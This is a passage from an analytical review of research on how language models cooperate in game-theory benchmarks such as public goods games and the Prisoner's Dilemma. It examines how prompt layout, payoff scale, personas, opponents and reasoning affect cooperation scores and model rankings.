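Scores also vary by game, which an average over four games hides. The models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the repeated public goods game and traveler's dilemma, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round, before any other player had given them a reason to.

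### The designs side by side

The public goods experiment in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a useful contrast because its prompts give the models no goal. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every player receives 20 tokens, joins one of two groups, and decides how many tokens to put into that group's pool. The pool is then multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the group's members.

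If all seven join the same group, a player gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token it gives, so each player does best individually by keeping everything. But if everyone gives everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

One of the two groups also allows sanctions. Its members get 20 more tokens, which they can keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent gives the recipient one token as a reward or takes away three as a punishment.

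| Study | Games | Goal in the prompt | Opponents | Rounds | History shown | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affonso | ten cooperation games | none in the example prompt | fixed strategies; 16 models also play each other and themselves | usually ten, known | all rounds | cooperation rate |
| Tewolde and colleagues | four social dilemmas | maximise own points | the six entries, including copies | 80% chance of another | last 3 | normalised payoff |
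| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | public goods with optional sanctions | none | copies of the same model | 15 | last 5 | tokens contributed |
| Fontana and colleagues | Prisoner's Dilemma | most points in the long run | players that move at random | 100, known | last 10, plus totals | cooperation rate, likely strategy |

No two rows match in more than a couple of columns. The newest models in these studies date from early 2026, so the scores don't describe later models.

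### Which scores can be compared

Six models appear in at least two of the three most recent studies. The table shows public goods contributions as a share of the 20 tokens.

| Model | Affonso: cooperation rate | Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues: share contributed | *CoopEval*: mean payoff under repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 19.9% | 94% | |
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 31.0% | 72% | |
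| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 74% | |
| GPT-4o | | 69% | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 56.8% | | 0.65 |

The numbers in each row measure different things, so subtracting one from another makes no sense. The 74-point gap between Llama's scores, for example, doesn't mean that Llama was 74 points less cooperative in one study than in the other. It is fairer to compare how the studies rank the same models, provided that the models in each study faced similar conditions.

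Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o Mini meet that requirement reasonably well, since they all belong to the same test group in Affonso's study and all play copies of themselves in the public goods experiment. Llama is the most cooperative of the three in the public goods experiment and the least cooperative in Affonso's study.

The available data don't show what caused the reversal. The possibility of sanctions may have encouraged Llama to give, or Llama may do well with copies of itself and badly with other models. It may also have misunderstood one of the games. In Affonso's data, Llama cooperated 14.3% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22.2% of the time after its opponent defected, the opposite of reciprocity. Affonso can't say whether this pattern reflects contrarian reasoning or a side effect of training.

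Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also rank in the opposite order in Affonso's study and *CoopEval*, but the comparison isn't sound because the two models faced different opponents in Affonso's study, and their payoffs in *CoopEval* are too close to show which did better.

Payoffs pose a further problem. In *CoopEval*'s Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives its partner 2. If a model cooperates in a share p of rounds and its partners cooperate in a share q, its normalised payoff is

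2q − p.

A model that cooperates 80% of the time with partners who cooperate 65% of the time gets a payoff of 0.5, and so does a model that cooperates 20% of the time with partners who cooperate 35% of the time. Payoff therefore doesn't show which model is more cooperative, and a model that cooperates less gets a higher payoff if its partners' behaviour stays the same. In *CoopEval*'s one-shot games, GPT-4o cooperated the most and had the lowest average payoff (−0.13), while GPT-5.2 nearly always defected and had the highest (0.14).

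The average over all players is more informative, because it also counts the cooperation of each player's partners. In this game, the average of 2q − p over everyone equals the overall cooperation rate. The rise from 0.07 to 0.59, however, averages four games, and this relationship doesn't hold in the trust game. If the first player invests and the second keeps everything, their payoffs are 0 and 20, which give the same average as an even split of 10 each. The rise therefore shows that repetition made the models much better off as a group, but not that they cooperated in 59% of decisions.

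### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded from these results that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, are worse at sustaining cooperation.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Share giving 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
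| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (January 2025) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 5.4 | 69% |

All four ordinary models gave more than every reasoning entry. The researchers also tested Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini with different game parameters and with a prompt written as a story. Llama still tended to cooperate and o1-mini to defect, so the contrast between those two doesn't depend on a single setting.

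Reasoning may not have caused the difference. The five reasoning entries cover only three models, all from OpenAI, so something else in how OpenAI trained them could be responsible. The researchers varied the amount of reasoning only for o3-mini, which gave more as its reasoning effort increased. That trend is uncertain because the figures for o3-mini at high effort and for o1-preview come from a single run each, but it doesn't support the idea that more reasoning means less giving.

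Better evidence that reasoning can reduce cooperation comes from an older experiment that changed only the instruction to reason. In *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) had ten copies of GPT-3.5 (January 2024 version) play several games for 20 rounds. Their benchmark gives the highest score to the move with the best individual payoff, so a player who contributes nothing to a public good gets 100. Adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" raised the public goods score by 14.9 points and the diner's dilemma score by 78.5, which means the models contributed less and ordered the expensive dish far more often. The result covers only one model, which is now very old.

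*CoopEval*, which shares two authors with *Corrupted by Reasoning*, reports, however, that models without special reasoning training also defect in one-shot games. It suggests that developers may have trained ordinary models on text written by reasoning models, which would reduce the difference between the two kinds.

However, this result is a poor test of how reasoning affects cooperation. The prompts told the models to maximise their own points, and in most of the games defection is the obvious way to do that in a single round. Nearly every entry defected, so reasoning could hardly lower cooperation further. The prompts also asked every entry, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, to think step by step, except the non-reasoning Gemini 3 Flash entry.

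GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one action was best whatever the others did, but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". A cooperation rate of about 50% may therefore come partly from deliberate random choice, and needn't mean that the model was more willing to cooperate.

The cleanest comparisons use the same model with and without extra reasoning. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash earned 0.63 under repetition with reasoning and 0.65 without, a negligible difference. In Affonso's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with extended thinking and 39.8% without, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with it and 28.5% without. Each of Affonso's rates is based on hundreds of games, and the models in each pair belong to the same test group.

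A third comparison is looser because it involves two separately trained models. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 (January 2025) cooperated 36.6% of the time, while V3 cooperated 31.0% of the time. R1's rate was higher because it cooperated more often after its opponent defected (22.8% of the time, compared with 8.8% for V3). After its opponent cooperated, R1 cooperated slightly less often than V3.

These pairs understate how much reasoning could matter, because the ordinary versions in Affonso's study could also write out their thoughts before choosing. Still, the pairs make it unlikely that extended thinking generally makes a cooperative model selfish. OpenAI's early reasoning models did free-ride more in one public goods game, but that result doesn't extend to reasoning models in general.

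### Do larger models defect less?

A large tournament suggests the opposite, that larger and more capable models cooperate more. The post *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma* describes about 10,000 repeated games among more than 100 models, roughly two games for each pair. Within a series of related models, the smaller ones defected more. There was only a limited link between defecting and winning, with a correlation below 0.5. GLM-4.5, a mid-2025 model from the Chinese company Zhipu, ranked in the top 15 while cooperating a lot, often by persuading its opponent to settle for a draw.

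Wins and draws are an odd way to score this game. If winning means finishing with more points than the opponent, tit-for-tat can never win, because it defects only after its opponent has. Two models that cooperate throughout only draw, although both earn far more than a model that wins a game of near-constant defection. The persuasion also suggests that the players could message each other, unlike in the other benchmarks. The cooperation finding doesn't depend on the ranking, but the post gives no rates to show how large the difference is.

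In some of Affonso's results, larger models also cooperated more. Within the same test group, GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated more than GPT-4.1 Nano, and GPT-5 Mini slightly more than GPT-5 Nano. The full-size models had higher rates still, but they faced different opponents, so those comparisons are less reliable.

Huang and colleagues provide a counterexample within a single benchmark. The table gives their scores for three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 (July 2024) and for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024 version). A higher score means more selfish play.

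| Model | Public goods game | Diner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.2 | 0.9 |

Larger Llama models act more selfishly than smaller ones in the public goods game but less selfishly in the diner's dilemma. GPT-4 Turbo gave very little to the pool in the public goods game, yet in the diner's dilemma it almost always ordered the cheap dish, which lowers the bill the diners share.

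Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's choices reflect a tendency to avoid risk and spend little, rather than a willingness to cooperate. A player that avoids spending looks selfish in the public goods game, because it keeps its tokens, but generous in the diner's dilemma, because it chooses the cheap dish.

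## Experiments that reword the game and keep its incentives

Published benchmarks differ in too many ways to show which difference changed a score. A controlled experiment changes one part of the prompt and keeps the rest the same. The rewordings in this section leave the payoffs unchanged, and one experiment instead multiplies every payoff by the same number. A player who cares only about points has no obvious reason to play differently after either kind of change.

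### One persona in three layouts

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0). Each model played against four fixed opponents (tit-for-tat, always cooperate, always defect and one that moved at random) and against a copy of itself with the same prompt. The researchers ran each condition 30 times.

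The prompt began with a persona, a short description of the character the model should play. This character maximises its long-term payoff, studies the opponent for patterns to exploit, tries to gain an advantage and stays competitive. The researchers wrote the persona as two sentences of prose, as four bullet points and as a small table.

In self-play, GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of its decisions with the prose version, 23.0% with the bullets and 97.0% with the table. The changes for all four models, in percentage points, were as follows.

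| Model | From prose to bullets | From prose to table | From bullets to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 | +74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 | +63.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 | −6.3 |

Prose produced the most cooperation in every model, but the effects of the other two layouts varied. Cooperation fell mainly with bullets in GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and fell about equally with bullets and the table in Gemini 2.5 Flash. It changed little in DeepSeek-V3.2. Chance can't explain the drop for GPT-5.2, which has a 95% confidence interval of 62 to 88 points.

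GPT-5.2 probably cooperated in almost every round of a few games and hardly at all in most of the others, so its 23% average doesn't mean that it cooperated in two or three rounds of every game. The confidence interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 35 percentage points between games, which is close to the largest possible for that average. The reported payoffs imply that both copies defected in nearly three-quarters of the rounds and both cooperated in about a fifth, so they rarely made different moves.

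### Whether the three versions mean the same thing

The prose and bullet versions differ slightly in content. In the prose, the character adjusts its strategy to gain advantage "while staying competitive". In the bullets, "Stay strategic and competitive" is a separate instruction, which gives competition a little more weight. Some of the drop from prose to bullets could therefore come from the change in meaning rather than the change in format.

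That explanation doesn't account for the difference between the bullets and the table, which contain the same four phrases word for word. The table only adds a label to each phrase: Goal, Observation focus, Strategy and Style. GPT-5.2 still cooperated 74 points more with the table than with the bullets, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 63 points more.

The table's labels may have resolved a conflict within the persona. Two copies of a model earn the most over ten rounds by cooperating, but an instruction to gain an advantage suggests defecting. In the table, "Goal" marks the long-term payoff as the aim and "Style" makes competitiveness a matter of manner, whereas the bullets give all four instructions equal rank. This is a guess, and the experiment can't test it without a persona that lacks the conflict. If it is right, a neutral prompt would be less sensitive to layout. Either way, 98.2%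 isn't GPT-5.2's default cooperation rate, because every version of the prompt tells it to look for ways to exploit the other player.

### One experiment in two papers

The position paper *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, May 2026) reports nearly the same results from the same game, models and number of runs. The gap between prose and bullets was 76 points for GPT-5.2, about 77 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

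Ye and colleagues describe the October paper as an extension of the earlier one, which used selected results from the same settings. They don't state outright that the runs are the same, but the two papers should count as one experiment. Neither paper includes a replication by another group.

In the May paper's games against the opponent that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table persona than with the prose persona, and 1.46 more than with the bulleted persona. A player earns 3 points by cooperating with this opponent and 5 by defecting, so 2.00 is the largest possible gap. GPT-5.2 must therefore have defected in every round with the table persona and cooperated in every round with the prose persona. With the bulleted persona, it defected in about 27% of rounds.

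These figures also help to rule out a software fault. If the program can't read a model's answer after one retry, it records a defection, so a layout that led to unreadable answers would lower the cooperation rate. With the bullets, unreadable answers can account for at most 27% of the moves against the constant cooperator, so they are unlikely to explain the 77% defection rate in self-play, where the prompt asks for the same answer format.

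### Does playing against a copy magnify the effect?

Ye and colleagues argue that the effect of a small change in a prompt can grow as models react to each other, which they call a butterfly effect. To measure it, they calculate how much a change of wording shifts the cooperation rate against each of the four fixed opponents, and average the sizes of these shifts, ignoring their direction. They then subtract this average from the size of the shift in self-play. A positive result is amplification, and a negative one is attenuation.

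When the prompt changed from prose to bullets, GPT-5.2 shifted by an average of 0.271, or 27 points, against fixed opponents and by 0.752 in self-play. The difference is 0.481 (confidence interval 0.327 to 0.622). The next table includes the change from prose to table, which the paper's main text doesn't discuss in this context.

| Model | Prose to bullets: fixed opponents | Self-play | Prose to table: fixed opponents | Self-play |
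|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.752 | 0.589 | 0.012 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.315 | 0.777 | 0.429 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.070 | 0.357 | 0.074 | 0.360 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.101 | 0.013 | 0.055 | 0.077 |

Switching from prose to a table had a large effect on GPT-5.2 against fixed opponents and almost none in self-play. The appendix applies the measure to 48 combinations of model and wording change, including the changes of framing and history format described below. In 9 of them, the wording change had a larger effect in self-play than against fixed opponents. The effect was smaller in 15 and not detectably different in the other 24. Ten of those 15 are from Claude Haiku 4.5. Self-play therefore sometimes amplifies the effect of wording, but these results don't show that it generally does.

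Even where the effect is larger in self-play, interaction may not be the only cause, because self-play changes both players' prompts. Suppose a new persona by itself lowers a model's cooperation rate by 10 points, and the rate falls by a further 0.6 points for every point by which its partner's falls. Against an opponent that doesn't react, the model's rate falls by 10 points. When two copies play each other, the rate of a copy with the new persona falls by about 16 points if the other copy keeps the old prompt, and by 25 if both get the persona. Giving only one copy the new persona would separate the effect of interaction from the effect of changing both prompts, but Ye and colleagues didn't test this.

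The prompts also describe the opponent differently. Against fixed opponents, the prompt describes the other player as following a fixed policy unknown to the model. In self-play, it describes the other player as another model "with the same prompt framing". This difference must have affected how GPT-5.2 played with the table persona. The model defected in the first round of every game against the constant cooperator. In self-play it cooperated in 97% of all decisions, which means it cooperated in at least 70% of its opening moves. There is no history to respond to in the first round, and the prompt doesn't specify which fixed policy the opponent follows. Apart from a label calling the player Agent A or B, the description of the opponent is the only relevant difference between the two printed prompts.

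One possible reason is that a model has grounds to expect cooperation from an opponent it thinks reasons as it does, whereas it may look for weaknesses in a fixed policy. Whatever the reason, the measure combines the effect of this change of wording with the effect of interaction, so it can't show how much each contributes.

### Moral words, risky words and the record of past rounds

Ye and colleagues also kept the prose persona fixed and varied the description of the game. The canonical version calls it a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the moves "Cooperate" and "Defect". In the moralised version, a player can cooperate fairly with the other person or exploit them for personal gain. The risk version describes cooperating as safer but vulnerable, and defecting as riskier but potentially more rewarding.

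| Model | Canonical to moralised | Canonical to risk | Largest gap between any two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +19.3 | +4.7 | 19.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.8 | +3.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −9.0 | −7.5 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +2.2 | −6.7 | 8.8 |

These effects in self-play are much smaller than the largest effects of persona layout, and none of the three comparisons for Gemini 2.5 Flash is statistically significant. The direction also varies by model. The risk version raised cooperation slightly in Claude Haiku 4.5 and lowered it in DeepSeek-V3.2. Ye and colleagues wrote in May that moral language increased cooperation most consistently. This fits the self-play results for GPT-5.2, but the other three models show no common pattern.

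The risk version is a poor test of wording alone because part of it is misleading. Defecting is the safer move, since a player who cooperates may get 0 points and a player who defects always gets at least 1. The description conflicts with these payoffs, so a model's choice can depend on which of the two it follows. The moralised version describes the points accurately but adds a judgement about what is fair. Under the audit scheme that Ye and colleagues propose, a change of framing is relevant to a claim about cooperation, but a change of persona layout is not.

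The framing results also reveal a difference that the researchers didn't intend to test. Moral wording raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, so the rate under the canonical wording was at most 80.7%. The same prose persona had produced 98.2% in the persona experiment, at least 17 points more. The most likely cause is the rest of the prompt. The printed canonical text gives the goal as maximising total points, while the base prompt for self-play asks for "a reasonable action" and mentions that the other player has the same prompt framing. If so, a difference in supposedly neutral text had about as much effect as the moral language.

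For the third change, the researchers varied the format of the history, showing past rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without a summary of totals and cooperation rates. The largest gap between any two of the four versions was 6.2 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Only the GPT-5.2 gap is statistically significant, even though the Gemini gap is more than twice as large. Gemini's results must have varied a lot between runs, so 30 runs are too few to conclude that history format doesn't affect them.

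### The same game in larger and smaller numbers

Han and colleagues changed only the size of the payoffs. In their prompt, two players in a criminal interrogation choose between Option A (defection) and Option B (cooperation) and try to keep their penalties low. The researchers multiplied the basic penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000, so the largest penalty ranged from 0.1 to 10,000.

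They combined these ten sizes with five languages (English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic) and a one-line persona for each player, either "cooperative" or "selfish", which gives four pairings. Each combination ran ten times. Five models played copies of themselves, for 10,000 games in total. A sixth, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, brings the total to 12,000. Its results are in the supplement because the developer had marked that version as provisional.

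| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest | How it changed as penalties grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | dipped at fractional sizes, then recovered |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | rose steeply, then levelled off |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | stayed high throughout |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | fell slightly |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | went from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating |

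The gap between the highest and lowest of ten averages is always positive, even if the averages differ only by chance. To allow for this, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the size labels among the games and recalculated the gap. For all six models, shuffling almost never produced a gap as large as the real one. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a gap of only 7.2 points, failed this invariance check.

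Averaging the models would have hidden most of this. Individual models varied by 25 points on average across the sizes, but the average rate for the five main models varied by only 15, because their curves often moved in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. The trend the models share also depends heavily on Grok 4.20. Without that model, the shared effect in the variance breakdown is no longer statistically significant, although each of the other models still responds to scale in its own way.

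Noisy choice can't explain Grok's result, because the model's favoured move changed. The largest changes occurred where some or all of the penalties were fractions, so the models may be reacting to decimal notation. They may also weigh the penalties against parts of the prompt that stay fixed, such as the story and the persona. Han and colleagues list both possibilities, along with differences in training and exaggerated human reactions to stakes. Their experiment can't separate these explanations. Writing the same amount as "0.20 dollars" and "20 cents" would be one way to separate the effect of size from that of notation.

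### Languages and one-line personas

The effect of scale also depended on the language. The gap between the highest and lowest cooperation rates ranged from 8 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Arabic to 85.5 points for Grok 4.20 in English. Scale had the largest effect in English for four of the five main models, but the language with the most cooperation differed from model to model.

An error in two of the prompts makes the languages hard to compare. The Arabic and Chinese versions list penalties, as the others do, but tell the model to maximise a reward. A model that took this literally and tried to get the largest number would always choose Option B, which gives 10 instead of 6 if the other player picks A, and 2 instead of 0 if the other player picks B. The researchers count Option B as cooperation, so a selfish model that read the prompt this way would get a perfect cooperation score.

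Han and colleagues knew about the error and kept it so that their prompts matched an earlier study's. They warn against attributing differences between languages to language or culture. Comparisons of scale within a single language are still valid, because the sentence containing the error is the same at every scale. The English results alone show that changing the numbers can matter a great deal.

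The personas had stranger effects. The table shows the cooperation rate of players described as cooperative minus that of players described as selfish, in percentage points.

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

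At the two smallest penalty sizes, five of the six models cooperated more when described as selfish than when described as cooperative. At larger penalties, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more with the cooperative persona, but Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 still cooperated more with the selfish one. The sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, cooperated more with the cooperative persona at every size.

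The most likely explanation, according to Han and colleagues, is that the story leaves open whom the player should cooperate with. A "cooperative" suspect might help a partner in crime or help the police, and helping the police means defecting on the partner. If Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 understood the persona that way, they followed it well, but the scoring treats their choices as the opposite of what they intended. This would be a failure of construct validity. The ambiguity doesn't explain why two other models changed direction when the penalties grew.

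The personas also make the overall rates harder to interpret. Across all sizes, Qwen3 235B cooperated 7.2% of the time with the cooperative persona and 79.8% with the selfish one, so its average of 43.5% is far from its rate with either persona.

### What the strategy classifier adds

Han and colleagues also tested whether scale changes the models' strategies as well as how often they cooperate. They compared each player's ten moves with four rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. A player using the last rule repeats its previous move if the other player just cooperated and switches if the other just defected.

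A simple lookup finds every rule that predicts all ten moves. When several rules fit, or none does, a small neural network picks the closest one. The researchers trained it on simulated games, so they knew the true rule behind each example. It identified the true rule in 98.5% of new games like those it had trained on, but in only 81.1% of games where players departed from their rule in one move out of five.

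Most of the games match no rule exactly. Of the players labelled tit-for-tat, 94.6% made moves that none of the four rules fully predicts, as did 97.1% of those labelled win-stay, lose-shift. A rise in the share of tit-for-tat labels therefore means only that more games look somewhat like tit-for-tat. Han and colleagues also treat the labels as resemblances.

The exact matches are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the neural network. The share of players whose moves fit exactly one rule was lower in all five main models when the penalties were above the two smallest sizes. It fell from 32% to 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and from 45% to 17% for Grok 4.20, but the small drop for GPT-5.4 Nano could be chance. The share rose for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is not one of the five. The size of the penalties therefore changes the pattern of moves in most of these models, although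 the classifier can't identify the strategies behind the new patterns.

In a further analysis, a player's next move depended more on its own last move than on its partner's in all five main models. Qwen3 235B was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. This might suggest that the models reciprocate less than people often assume.

However, mixing the personas could produce part of the same pattern. If half the players cooperated 7.2% of the time and half 79.8%, as with Qwen3 235B, and all of them ignored the history, a player who had just cooperated would probably belong to the second group. Across both groups, players would therefore cooperate 74% of the time after cooperating themselves and 20% of the time after defecting. The analysis has to separate the two personas to show that a model tends to repeat its own moves.

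### Cover stories

Rewording can also change a game's social setting. In a 2024 study, Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 play several games with different incentives, each in settings such as international diplomacy, business and friendship. GPT-3.5 responded mainly to the setting. GPT-4 responded more to the incentives, though it distinguished only roughly between the games, and Llama 2 responded to both.

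All three models are now too old for their scores to matter, but the design is still useful. It varies both the incentives and the story, so it can distinguish a model that ignores only the story from one that ignores both.

In *Framing the Game* (2025), Isaac Robinson and John Burden used software to generate many more stories around the same game. The models' choices varied considerably with the context, but mostly predictably. The games were one-shot, as were Lorè and Heydari's, so the results concern a model's first reaction to a situation. In a repeated game, the partner's moves could strengthen or weaken that reaction.

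### Whether the order of models survives

The payoff-scaling experiment shows that a change in wording may not raise or lower all models' scores together, which makes it more harmful to comparisons between them. Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27.4%, lower than any rate for the other four main models, to 91.0%, higher than any of theirs. Grok therefore ranked last at one payoff size and first at another.

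Other parts of the order stayed the same. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite cooperated more than GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 235B at every size. Its lowest rate was 68.2%, just above GPT-5.4 Nano's highest (68.0%) and far above the highest rates of the other two. These rates are averages over five languages and two personas, and the order could change more within a single language.

The persona experiment is less conclusive because Ye and colleagues state cooperation rates in the text only for GPT-5.2 and report changes for the other models. When the persona changed from prose to bullets, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 98.2% to 23.0%, while DeepSeek-V3.2's fell by only 1.3 percentage points. If DeepSeek-V3.2 cooperated between 25% and 98% of the time with the prose persona, it ranked below GPT-5.2 with prose and above it with bullets. That range is wide, so the two models likely switched order.

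With the bullets, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked below GPT-5.2, which cooperated 23.0% of the time. Haiku's rate fell by 77.7 points, so it can't have been above 22.3%. The bullets affected the two models so similarly that their order may not have changed. A ranking can therefore be stable for some pairs of models and unstable for others, depending on whether wording affects both models in the same way.

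In large comparisons that use one prompt, such as Affonso's ranking of 25 models, differences of a few points between neighbouring models could easily disappear under another reasonable wording. Larger differences are less likely to disappear, but the results for GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.20 show that even a 60-point gap can depend on a choice that looks trivial.

### People respond to names too

People also react to how a game is presented, so some might object that demanding complete stability from language models is unfair. The best-known example comes from *The Name of the Game* (2004), in which Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had Stanford University students play a seven-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Half of the students heard it called the Wall Street Game, and the other half the Community Game. In the first round, about a third cooperated in the Wall Street Game and about two-thirds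 in the Community Game.

The researchers had chosen the students by asking dormitory advisers who was most likely to cooperate or to defect. The students predicted to cooperate behaved much like those predicted to defect, while the name of the game made a large difference.

The experiment supports part of the objection, because a name can suggest what the other player will probably do. A model that cooperates more when a prompt describes defection as exploiting another person may be responding to the wording as people do.

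But the experiment also weakens the case for treating a cooperation rate as a trait. If the game's name can matter more than students' reputations among the people they live with, then a rate measured under one name is weak evidence of how cooperative those students are in general. The same caution applies to models, even if they react as people do.

The comparison with people also doesn't cover the largest effects in this section. "Wall Street" and "Community" have much more social meaning than bullet points or table cells containing the same phrases. Multiplying every penalty by the same number does change the apparent stakes, but according to Han and colleagues, people tend to respond to stakes in one direction within a given game. The models moved in different directions, one of them by more than 60 points.

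## Experiments that change the opponent, the length or the visible history

A player has good reason to respond to who its partner is, how long the game may last, what happened earlier and what is at stake. If an experiment changes one of these and the score stays the same, that can be more worrying than if the score had changed.

### One rule, several scores

Claude Opus 4.6's two rates in Affonso's study, 92.8% after cooperation and 4.5% after defection, show how much the opponents matter. If the opponents cooperated in a share q of the previous rounds, the model's cooperation rate is

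0.928q + 0.045(1 − q) = 0.045 + 0.883q.

The formula gives a cooperation rate of about 72% against opponents that cooperated 76% of the time and about 27% against opponents that cooperated 25% of the time, even though the model follows the same rule in both cases. The formula leaves out first rounds, when there is no previous move to respond to. If the model opened every ten-round game by cooperating, the two rates would be about 74% and 34%.

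The choice of opponents can also change how models rank. A model that cooperates in half of all rounds, whatever its opponent does, would rank below this one if opponents cooperated 76% of the time and above it if they cooperated 25% of the time. The order switches when opponents cooperate about 52% of the time.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, measured how opponents affected players with fixed rules. They asked two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and turned each strategy into a computer program. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, and each match lasted 1,000 rounds.

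GPT-4o's cooperative strategies cooperated 100% of the time with each other and 37% of the time with its aggressive strategies. The aggressive strategies cooperated 26% of the time with cooperative ones and 30% with each other. The two groups differed by 74 percentage points against cooperative opponents but by only 7 against aggressive ones. They would have scored nearly the same on a benchmark with mostly aggressive opponents.

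The number of rounds also affects the score, even if players aren't told when the game will end. Suppose two copies follow the 92.8% and 4.5% rule against each other, and both open with cooperation. Each cooperates 93% of the time in round 2 and 86% in round 3, and the rate keeps falling towards 38%. Over ten rounds the copies cooperate 76% of the time, but over 100 rounds only 44%, because an occasional unprovoked defection starts a run of retaliation from which the pair recovers slowly. Claude Opus 4.6 didn't play itself in Affonso's study, and its real rule is surely more complicated, but the example shows how the same behaviour could score very differently on a short benchmark and a long one.

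### Telling the model who its opponent is

Prompts differ in what they reveal about the opponent. In the previous section, GPT-5.2 opened differently depending on whether the prompt described a fixed policy or another model with the same prompt framing. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such information directly. It told nine models how similar the other player was to them, as a score from 0% to 100%, and then had them play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model made ten choices at each score.

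Without a similarity score, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With one, six models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often (70% of the time) at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating altogether at higher scores. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

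Expected payoffs may explain why the six models switched where they did. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the model with probability s and otherwise defects. With payoffs of (3, 2, 1, 0), cooperating earns an expected 2s points and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. If the other player instead makes the opposite choice whenever it doesn't match the model, defecting earns an expected s + 3(1 − s) points, and the threshold rises to 75%. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' written reasoning, the first more often.

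Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theorists say a player should treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar player will do, while causal decision theorists say it should ignore that evidence because its choice doesn't affect the other player's. GPT-5.4 mini tended to follow the causal reasoning, so its constant defection isn't simply a failure to understand the prompt. Researchers would have to define cooperativeness before counting either response as correct.

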